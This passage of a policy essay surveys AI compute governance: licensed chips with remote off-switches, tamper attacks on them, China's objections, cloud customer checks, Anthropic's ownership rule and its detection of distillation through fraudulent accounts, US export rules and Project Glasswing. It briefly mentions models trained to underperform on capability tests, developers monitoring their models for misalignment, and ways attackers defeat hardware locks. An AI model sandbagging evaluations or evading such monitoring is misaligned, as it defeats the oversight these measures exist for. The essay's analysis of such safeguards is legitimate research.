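1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip by its device number, grants it a certain amount of use and carries a serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.
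2. When the chip starts up, a security component checks that its firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, comes from the manufacturer and is not an older version without the restriction.
3. The firmware checks the licence's signature and device number. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
4. The chip records the new serial number in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, and adds the allowance to a meter.
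5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts until it receives another valid licence.

Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work, and the sample licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 590,000 seconds,

or about a week. The memory for serial numbers may be a tighter constraint, because Petrie thinks current chips might have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. With weekly licences, a hundred entries would last less than two years. The regulator could issue longer licences, but then a stolen chip would also keep working for longer.

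If an inspector found chips missing from a data centre, the inspector could have the chips' licences stopped without knowing where they had gone. Petrie also suggested that regulators could delay licences more widely if somebody discovered very dangerous capabilities in a new model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) develops this into an international "pause button". A central authority would allow each chip a fixed number of calculations, so that nobody could finish a very large training run without fresh approval. This would bind American developers as well as foreign ones, provided a law or treaty required the feature in their chips too.

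Petrie doesn't say who the regulator should be, but advises against leaving decisions to the manufacturers, who might approve questionable customers to avoid bad publicity.

### How strong the lock is

Intel already licenses hardware in a lower-stakes setting, selling some processors with features that work only after the customer buys a licence. But research on licensing AI chips is at an early stage, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Petrie guessed in 2024 that a firmware version might take six months to develop and a sturdier hardware version two to four years to deploy. CNAS thought leading firms could secure the hardware adequately in 18 months to four years.

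If any firmware version the manufacturer has signed contains a flaw in the lock, an owner who never updates the chip can go on exploiting it indefinitely. Petrie suggests that licensing would probably be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on some of its graphics cards in 2021. That precedent isn't very reassuring, because within weeks of launching one of those cards, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit.

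Physical attacks are harder to stop. Most chip security protects users from outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and a sealed case has to let that heat out. Tamper sensors will sometimes give false alarms, and in a cluster of thousands of chips even a low rate could interrupt training. The microscopes and ion beams that attackers use are also getting cheaper.

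How strong a chip's lock must be depends on whom it has to stop. CNAS distinguishes attackers who are very afraid of being caught, attackers who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and attackers who don't care about being caught. A reseller in Malaysia probably belongs in the first or second group. A government that has seized a data centre belongs in the third, and CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to stop a rich opponent with physical access. As an intermediate step, it recommends casings that show signs of tampering, backed by occasional inspections.

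Wiesner had similarly concluded in 1962 that only a self-destructing weapon could defeat an organised group that had captured it. O'Gara and colleagues consider self-destructing chips, including ones that contain nanothermite, a powder that burns hot enough to ruin the circuits.

### Ten thousand small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to make physical attacks impractical by scattering thousands of separate "security blocks" across each chip. Each block handles a small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. If a few blocks stop doing their jobs, the chip's results are wrong. An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but a thief would have to defeat most of these blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

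Each block has an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use. The reply is a licence signed for that number alone, so old licences don't work and the block needs no record of them. The allowance then falls by one with each operation. The block stores only a public key, so it holds no secret that someone could steal.

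Petrie estimates that a block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Some blocks would not rely on cryptography, in case somebody breaks it. Each of these blocks would share 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of monthly licences and some restarts, an eavesdropper might know half the bits. To forge a new licence, the eavesdropper would then have to guess about 25 bits, which could take up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts. If the block allows one attempt a second, trying them all would take about a year.

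This design exists only on paper, and Petrie acknowledges its limits. Petrie mainly assumes that the opponent is a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend. A state that openly attacks chips in its possession is a harder case, which Petrie calls the "ambitious" threat model. An enemy might also tamper with chips at the factory, so inspectors would have to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design.

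The signing keys are a security risk however many blocks there are. A thief who copied them could license every chip they covered, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable those chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, which protects against destruction but gives a thief more places to steal the keys from. Nuclear planners faced the same tradeoff when deciding how many commanders should hold the codes. Petrie also recommends licences that last for days, so that a data centre doesn't stop immediately if a cable is cut.

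A footnote in the paper mentions domestic regulators and parties to an international agreement as options for who should grant permission, but leaves the question outside the paper's scope. The politics would be very different depending on the choice, even though the circuits would be the same.

### One key or several

If the US government alone signed licences, and only exported chips needed them, a Malaysian data centre would depend on Washington's approval, while an American laboratory could train any model without it. This would be a stronger version of the Chip Security Act, which also leaves domestic chips uncovered.

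The British government's research agency ARIA commissioned a proposal, usually called flexHEG, that would divide the power differently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could produce a signed statement that, for example, a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. The design and code would be public so that a suspicious government could look for hidden controls.

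The owner could use a flexHEG device only to prove things to others, without it enforcing any rules. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could enforce rules, and whoever signs its updates would decide them. The signer might be the owner or a group of states.

The number of signatures matters as much as who signs. If a licence needs *k* signatures from a group of *n* states, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop a chip. With three states, the possibilities are:

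| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | No state can cut off a rival alone, but one lenient state can keep any chip running |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | Two states can act together against the third |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | Each state has a veto over everybody's chips |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer the first arrangement for preventing abuse, since all the major states would have to agree before anyone lost the use of a chip. They also discuss giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's computing. They don't expect either side to use this power often, but a country that was falling behind could threaten to use it to persuade the leading country to slow down or share its technology.

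Licences can be used to discriminate between customers, but a rule can apply to everyone. Under one possible rule, the devices would test a model's capabilities at intervals during training and halt the run if it scored above a threshold. This would apply to American and Chinese laboratories alike, and would address the danger that a developer loses control of its own system. The chip would then protect both sides, though imperfectly. Petrie and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to make such tests reliable when a developer has trained the model to underperform on them.

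The simplest scheme for changing the rules requires every approving state to sign an update. An update might last three months, after which the device needs a new one. A majority could extend the existing rules so that one state's refusal to sign wouldn't stall the whole system. The devices could also have permanent minimum permissions, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, so that small clusters or approved models could run regardless of what the governments decided.

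A safety agreement can also become a means of control. If one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, it can refuse to sign any change and keep its rivals bound. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this might make shared rules unacceptable to important states. They lean towards agreements that only verify what each side is doing, because a state that detects cheating can then respond at once, without first having to unlock its own chips.

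They also use a simple model of a two-sided race to argue that such agreements could last. They suppose that each side values winning at no more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power, that breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75 percent chance of winning, and that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, the expected value of breaking the agreement is

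0.90 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

against 1 for keeping it. That is close to break-even, so the result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win. If winning is worth twice the present balance, the figure rises to 1.35 and cheating pays. Representative Mast and Senator Scott talk about the race with China as if they would put the value at least that high, though politicians' speeches are a poor guide to what a government would do with evidence of real danger.

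Petrie and colleagues expect the hardware to begin under US export controls, perhaps as a condition for data centres in countries that the US only partly trusts. Governments might later extend it to their own laboratories after a serious incident or a frightening discovery. Foreign experts would then examine the design and take sample chips apart. This is a plausible way to get the devices built, since a market would already exist. But the first foreign owners would know the hardware as something the US imposed on them, and might not accept the same device later as neutral.

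Even a trusted device couldn't detect whether someone searching for software flaws intends to repair or exploit them. A developer might also evade a limit on model size by training several smaller models separately and combining them, although this would probably make the system less capable. Full development could take years, so the devices might arrive too late.

### China summons Nvidia

Chinese regulators objected to American off-switches before any law required one. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. About two weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there again. The regulator wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks and provide supporting documents. *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025)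 quotes the regulator's statement that American AI experts had revealed "mature" technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. The statement also mentioned lawmakers' calls for location tracking, and CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported on Senator Cotton's bill.

The regulator apparently didn't name the experts. American researchers had argued in public that Nvidia's chips already contained most of what a licensing system needed. They were trying to persuade Congress that the work was feasible, but in Beijing the same argument could serve as evidence of a threat. Still, the regulator overstated the argument, since Petrie and CNAS had described features that somebody could build on and had said that the work remained to be done.

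Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). Within a week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a company blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was also aimed at Washington, since it argues that Nvidia's chips should never have such controls. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

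The post's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted communications, but the government could obtain a key to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that its mere existence made people trust the technology less.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the licensing proposals. CNAS explicitly rejects secret monitoring and insecure backdoors, and flexHEG's design would be public. Clipper gave the government a way to read private messages, which licensing doesn't require. But Nvidia is right that a central key creates a single point of failure, as Petrie's own list of attacks confirms. Openness also doesn't satisfy a buyer who, even after reading all the code, doesn't want a foreign government to decide each week whether the chips run.

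The post also defended monitoring software that customers control as quite different from a kill switch. Nvidia now plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which makes the distinction less clear, even though the software cannot disable a chip.

### Whether buyers go elsewhere

After the summons, the same regulator told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2025. Security was probably not the only motive, because Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers.

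Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese chipmakers had 41 percent. Most of the fall can't be due to fear of off-switches, because the United States had banned Nvidia's best chips from China in October 2022, almost three years before the summons. Mills attributes the fall to export controls. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and has an interest in saying so, but the market figures are consistent with that view.

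Losing Chinese customers might not worry an American official who already wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Buyers in other countries matter more, because smugglers operate there and because those buyers can choose whether to buy American chips. CNAS itself warned that broad export controls could alienate partner nations and encourage companies to remove American parts from their supply chains. It recommended discussing on-chip controls early with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, all important to the chip industry.

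European allies have already had a similar argument about fighter aircraft. In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, politicians in several countries asked whether the United States could disable the F-35s it had sold them. The Pentagon said the aircraft had no kill switch, but Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted supporting Denmark's purchase. Denmark was then under pressure from President Trump over Greenland, and Jarlov could imagine the Americans threatening to deactivate Danish weapons. Even without a switch, the buyers needed American spare parts and software updates. An AI chip with an expiring licence would make that dependence explicit, because the buyer would have to renew the licence by a set date to keep using the chip.

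Some buyers might still accept these chips. O'Gara and colleagues argue that controls built into chips could spare third countries from wider export bans, and a Malaysian company would probably rather have licensed chips than none. Alternatives are also scarce for now, since Huawei can't make enough AI chips even for Chinese buyers.

That scarcity gives Washington some leverage, but perhaps not for long. The mechanism covers only the chips that contain it, which excludes every unlicensed chip already in use, and manufacturers are making more of those. The buyers with the most to hide would probably be the first to switch to other chips. NATO's members had less choice in 1962, since no other supplier would lend them hydrogen bombs. France built its own because it didn't want its defence to depend on an American decision.

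### What Washington told Moscow about its locks

The United States also tried to get the Soviet Union to adopt PALs voluntarily. In December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them and perhaps install something similar. A Soviet officer firing without orders would have endangered Americans too, and describing the idea of a coded lock revealed little about how to build a warhead.

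Later administrations were more guarded. In the 1990s the Clinton administration declined to share PAL technology with China. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but did not give it PALs. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that some officials feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that American equipment might contain a hidden kill switch.

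In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether the United States shared such technology depended largely on how complex it was. A government can pass on a simple safety measure by describing it, but a complex one requires know-how that engineers acquire by working together, and that contact may expose secrets about the weapon. The early lock was a switch and a combination. Later versions were embedded deep in the warhead, so they were harder to explain without also explaining the warhead.

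Chip licensing looks more like the later PALs. The principle is already public, but it is difficult to build a casing that a national laboratory can't tamper with. Aarne and Petrie note that physical protection is a less established science than cryptography, so rival states might have to design the casing together and justify every choice to each other. That could conflict with American export policy, which aims to keep China from learning how to make advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc instead build the casings for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. They would not let a rival build the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw could let that rival shut down the other bloc's chips.

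The Soviet precedent supports only some of these designs. Soviet engineers who copied the PAL would have set their own codes, so the United States would have gained no power over Soviet weapons. The seller of a licensed export chip, however, keeps the key. McNaughton's speech is therefore a better precedent for publishing the flexHEG design than for selling locked chips to foreigners. An American licensing scheme would meet something closer to Pakistan's suspicion.

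Soviet leaders also had their own reason to want locks on nuclear weapons, because an officer who fired without permission would be defying their authority. The United States could benefit from Soviet locks without verifying that they existed. A limit on AI training is different because a state that obeys it may fall behind one that cheats, so neither would accept the limit without a way to verify that the other was complying.

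Finally, a delay in authorising a nuclear weapon does little harm in peacetime, because the weapon sits unused, but AI chips earn money every hour they run. If a licensing authority stopped responding because of a fault or a political quarrel, the data centres that relied on it would begin to shut down as soon as their current licences ran out.

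## Checking customers and monitoring how models are used

A location check does not stop a customer from renting chips in somebody else's data centre. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. A month later Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes both cases and considers such rentals legal under the law of the time, even from data centres inside the United States.

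Catching this kind of use requires finding out who the customers are or what they are doing. Most of that work falls to the companies that own the servers.

### What a provider can see

A cloud company that rents out machines knows which account is using them, how it pays, and how many chips it has and for how long, but may know little about the person behind the account. American providers told the Commerce Department in 2021 that they had no standard set of questions for new customers, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Providers could also look at what customers run, but according to Tan, they generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy.

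A developer that runs its own model for customers can see more, because every request and answer passes through its servers as text. That is too much for people to read, so software does most of the reviewing.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has described how it detects people collecting Claude's answers in bulk. Its systems look for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment methods or coordinated activity. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, look for suspicious patterns in the requests. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is harmless, but tens of thousands of close variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting the answers. The company then tries to identify who is behind the accounts, bans the accounts, and passes technical indicators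 to other AI developers, cloud companies and "relevant authorities".

The provider controls access, since it can close an account without asking a court or an agency. Telling the government is a separate decision. In June 2026, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes this reporting as voluntary.

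### The proposal of January 2024

The first American plan for checking cloud customers was aimed at hackers. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, using them for theft and espionage, and moving on before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. President Biden issued a second order covering AI in October 2023, and BIS combined the two in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* in January 2024 (BIS, 2024).

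Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment. They would also have kept the internet addresses each customer connected from, with the date and time of each connection, according to the National Law Review. The same checks would have applied to a customer's foreign owners. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, this meant anyone with substantial control or a stake of at least 25 percent. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to check their customers too. BIS pointed out that other industries already make similar checks to guard against fraud, theft and help for terrorists.

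The proposal would also have required a provider to tell the Commerce Department whenever a foreign person used its machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The provider would have had to report at least the customer's name and the existence of the training run. The department could have banned or restricted accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country from which many attackers operated.

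Many safety advocates want advance notice of dangerous training runs, whatever the trainer's nationality. But this rule would have required providers of rented machines to report a run only when the customer was foreign.

Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET supported the identity checks but asked BIS to delay the AI reporting requirement until allied governments had similar rules. Otherwise, they argued, both honest and malicious developers might move to foreign providers that didn't have to report them. They also asked BIS to explain more clearly which risks it meant to address by monitoring AI models. It is hard to choose a sensible threshold for a "large" model without knowing what dangers it is supposed to pose.

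The rule never took effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as proposed but not enacted. In *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a supporter of such checks notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed them, but still describes a "glaring gap" in oversight. A security argument and support from two administrations were not enough to get the rule enacted. Cost may have been part of the reason. Foreign customers were the main target, but American cloud companies would have paid for the checks, and some of those who commented in 2021 expected to lose business to foreign competitors.

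### Anthropic's ownership rule

While the government's rule was still unfinished, Anthropic adopted its own restriction. It did not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies were using the model through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025), the company excluded any organisation controlled by owners in a country it doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

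If a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Singapore software firm, the firm can't use Claude, even if all its staff are Singaporean. A Chinese citizen working for a French company can use it, because the rule concerns who controls the organisation.

Anthropic said it barred Chinese-controlled firms because Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also said these firms might use Claude to build products for the military, or to improve their own AI and compete with American companies. Competition is a commercial concern as well as a security one. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to the country, and TRT Afrika's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that it could cost Anthropic hundreds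 of millions in revenue.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid others from distilling Claude.

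In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks on an industrial scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, whose use of Nvidia chips helped to prompt the Chip Security Act, was responsible for over 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total.

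The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might also reach. That helps explain why Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The company presented this mainly as a danger to national security. American developers train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a copy is unlikely to keep those safeguards. Foreign laboratories could also pass the copied abilities to armies, intelligence services and surveillance systems. If they published the copy's weights, nobody could monitor its use.

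The activity Anthropic described fits some of these fears better than others. The laboratories mostly wanted help with reasoning, coding, data analysis and using software tools. Better coding could help an attacker, but none of the listed targets involved biology. The clearest link to the Chinese state was that DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to rewrite questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways a censor would accept. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

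Anthropic also used the episode to defend export controls on chips. It argued that much of the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress came from American models, so people were wrong to take that progress as a sign that the controls had failed. It added that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. This is true of the training, which happens on the laboratory's machines. But Claude's answers came from chips that served Anthropic's customers, so tracking exported chips would not have revealed the copying.

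The ownership rule didn't keep the three laboratories out either, because they reached Claude through resellers and accounts that hid who they were. Anthropic had to study how the accounts behaved before it could connect them to companies it had already excluded.

### The rental rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act to change this. The first version lapsed in the Senate, and the second was still pending there in May 2026.

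The administration had meanwhile started asking chip exporters about their remote customers. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened some chip sales to China to case-by-case review and required exporters to list any planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is.

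A broader rule followed on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance.

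The unit is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips were well above that threshold, but Tan considers them enough only to adapt a leading model, and orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The threshold therefore covers much smaller projects than the training runs that worry most safety advocates.

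Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. If a Malaysian company and an American one opened identical data centres in the same city, only the Malaysian company would need a licence for its chips.

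The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this rule, although BIS normally writes its own. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop people from using remote access to get around existing limits on American technology. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

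The rule depends little on what the chips are used for, though it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. It would cover a Chinese hospital group training a cancer detector above the threshold, but not a British company training a model for cyberattacks in the same building.

Security agencies may disagree about whether they want these customers removed. American law allows the government to collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Tan suggests that leaving Chinese developers on American services could show intelligence agencies how advanced those developers are. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer to rent in Southeast Asia most likely because they want to avoid this surveillance.

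### Sorting by owner and sorting by conduct

A check designed to find Chinese companies collects passports, addresses and shareholdings, so it catches different people from a check designed to find dangerous requests, which has to look at the requests.

| User | Check on nationality or ownership | Check on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned firm doing ordinary office work | Excludes it | Lets it through |
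| Chinese laboratory using accounts in other names | Misses it unless the real owner comes to light | May notice the pattern |
| American criminal writing malicious code | Lets the criminal through | May notice the requests |
| American government agency | Lets it through | Depends on the contract |
| The developer's own staff and models | Lets them through | Works only if the developer monitors itself |

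Ownership checks have practical advantages over rules about conduct. A compliance officer can apply a rule about shareholdings without deciding whether code is malicious, and an official can audit the result. Under a rule about conduct, somebody has to define dangerous use and distinguish it from a security researcher's legitimate work. The programmes that reserve the strongest models for approved users try to combine both kinds of rule.

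An agency worried about China may not see the last three rows of the table as failures, because it never asked for protection against Americans. Somebody worried about catastrophic misuse would care about the American criminal as much as a foreign one. The fourth row concerns whether a company may restrict its own government's use of a model, which Anthropic and the Pentagon have disputed.

### Watching the model

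All these checks treat the user as the possible danger, but a misaligned model can cause harm even when every user is honest and authorised.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, saw a mild version of this in 2026. While testing a model built for long-running tasks in limited internal use, it found kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access and used the findings to build new tests. Checking the users' identities would not have helped, because they worked for OpenAI.

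*How we detect frontier model misalignment* says that by October the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, on models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. An American developer training its own model has no customer to check, so neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule would provide similar monitoring.

Some of the records used to find misuse by customers can also be used to find misbehavior by the model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a reasoning model to search real conversations for user responses that suggest the model they were using did something wrong. A company that already reviews conversations for misuse could add this search fairly cheaply.

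### Privacy

A provider has to check every customer to find out which ones are foreign, so under the 2024 proposal American customers would also have had to show their nationality. A log of the time and internet address of every connection also reveals a lot about when and where people work.

Some commenters asked the Commerce Department in 2021 to respect European and Californian data-protection law. Many others wanted regulations giving American police more access to certain internet records. BIS replied that its proposal was consistent with the government's legal obligations, because the law either didn't protect the information or made an exception for it. That answers the legal objection, but a foreign customer might still not want an American company to keep a file on them that American intelligence could obtain.

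Anthropic's report shows that a developer can identify the people behind accounts. The company traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. These people broke the company's terms and probably don't deserve much sympathy, but similar methods might identify a journalist or dissident who used a false name for protection.

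Anthropic looks at how customers use Claude, so it can't answer privacy concerns the way cloud companies usually do, by saying they don't look at what customers run. It argues that copying on this scale is clearly different from normal use, and says it wants countermeasures that don't make Claude worse for legitimate customers. It describes what it shares with others as technical indicators, a term that usually means data such as internet addresses, not whole conversations.

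The company also has an answer to the objection that its ownership rule punishes people for where their employer comes from. It says Chinese-controlled companies face legal pressure whatever their staff personally want. That is a fair reason to distrust such a company as a whole, but the announcement mentions no exemption for a subsidiary that could show it was independent.

The 2024 proposal would have let a provider apply for an exemption from identity checks, which depended on the Commerce Department accepting the provider's programme for deterring abuse. Customers of an exempt provider would have handed over fewer documents, but the provider would probably have had to monitor their activity more closely.

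## Restricting who gets the strongest models and their weights

Monitoring usually reveals misuse only after it has started. Officials and developers have also tried to choose in advance who can use the most capable models. The US government first did this by country.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured buyers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* also describes new terms for approved data centres and controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose weights the developer does not release.

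The exceptions divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get practically none. The remaining countries, well over a hundred of them, received quotas. Each could take 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, in the same unit that the rental rule of November 2026 later used:

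790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100 chips.

The control on weights covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It restricted sending the weights abroad, so foreign customers could still use a model hosted on an American server. BIS left out models whose weights were already public, and it did not want to control closed models weaker than the best public ones. That was sensible, because restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model.

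Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members faced chip quotas, including the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The tiers also divided the EU's customs union, since a German firm could buy chips freely while its Polish subsidiary came under a quota.

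On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

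In the meantime, BIS issued three guidance documents. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists their subjects as chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips. The US government then negotiated with countries one at a time, starting in the Gulf that same week, and later rules on chip sales and rentals came piecemeal. The AI Diffusion Rule's security requirements for storing advanced chips, which would have made theft harder for anyone, were dropped along with its quotas. Its control on model weights, the first of its kind, was not replaced for more than a year.

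### Project Glasswing

The next large restriction came from a company, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

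Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

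Anthropic chose the recipients itself, though it was discussing the model with American officials. The announcement also used the control framing, describing the model's abilities as another reason the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

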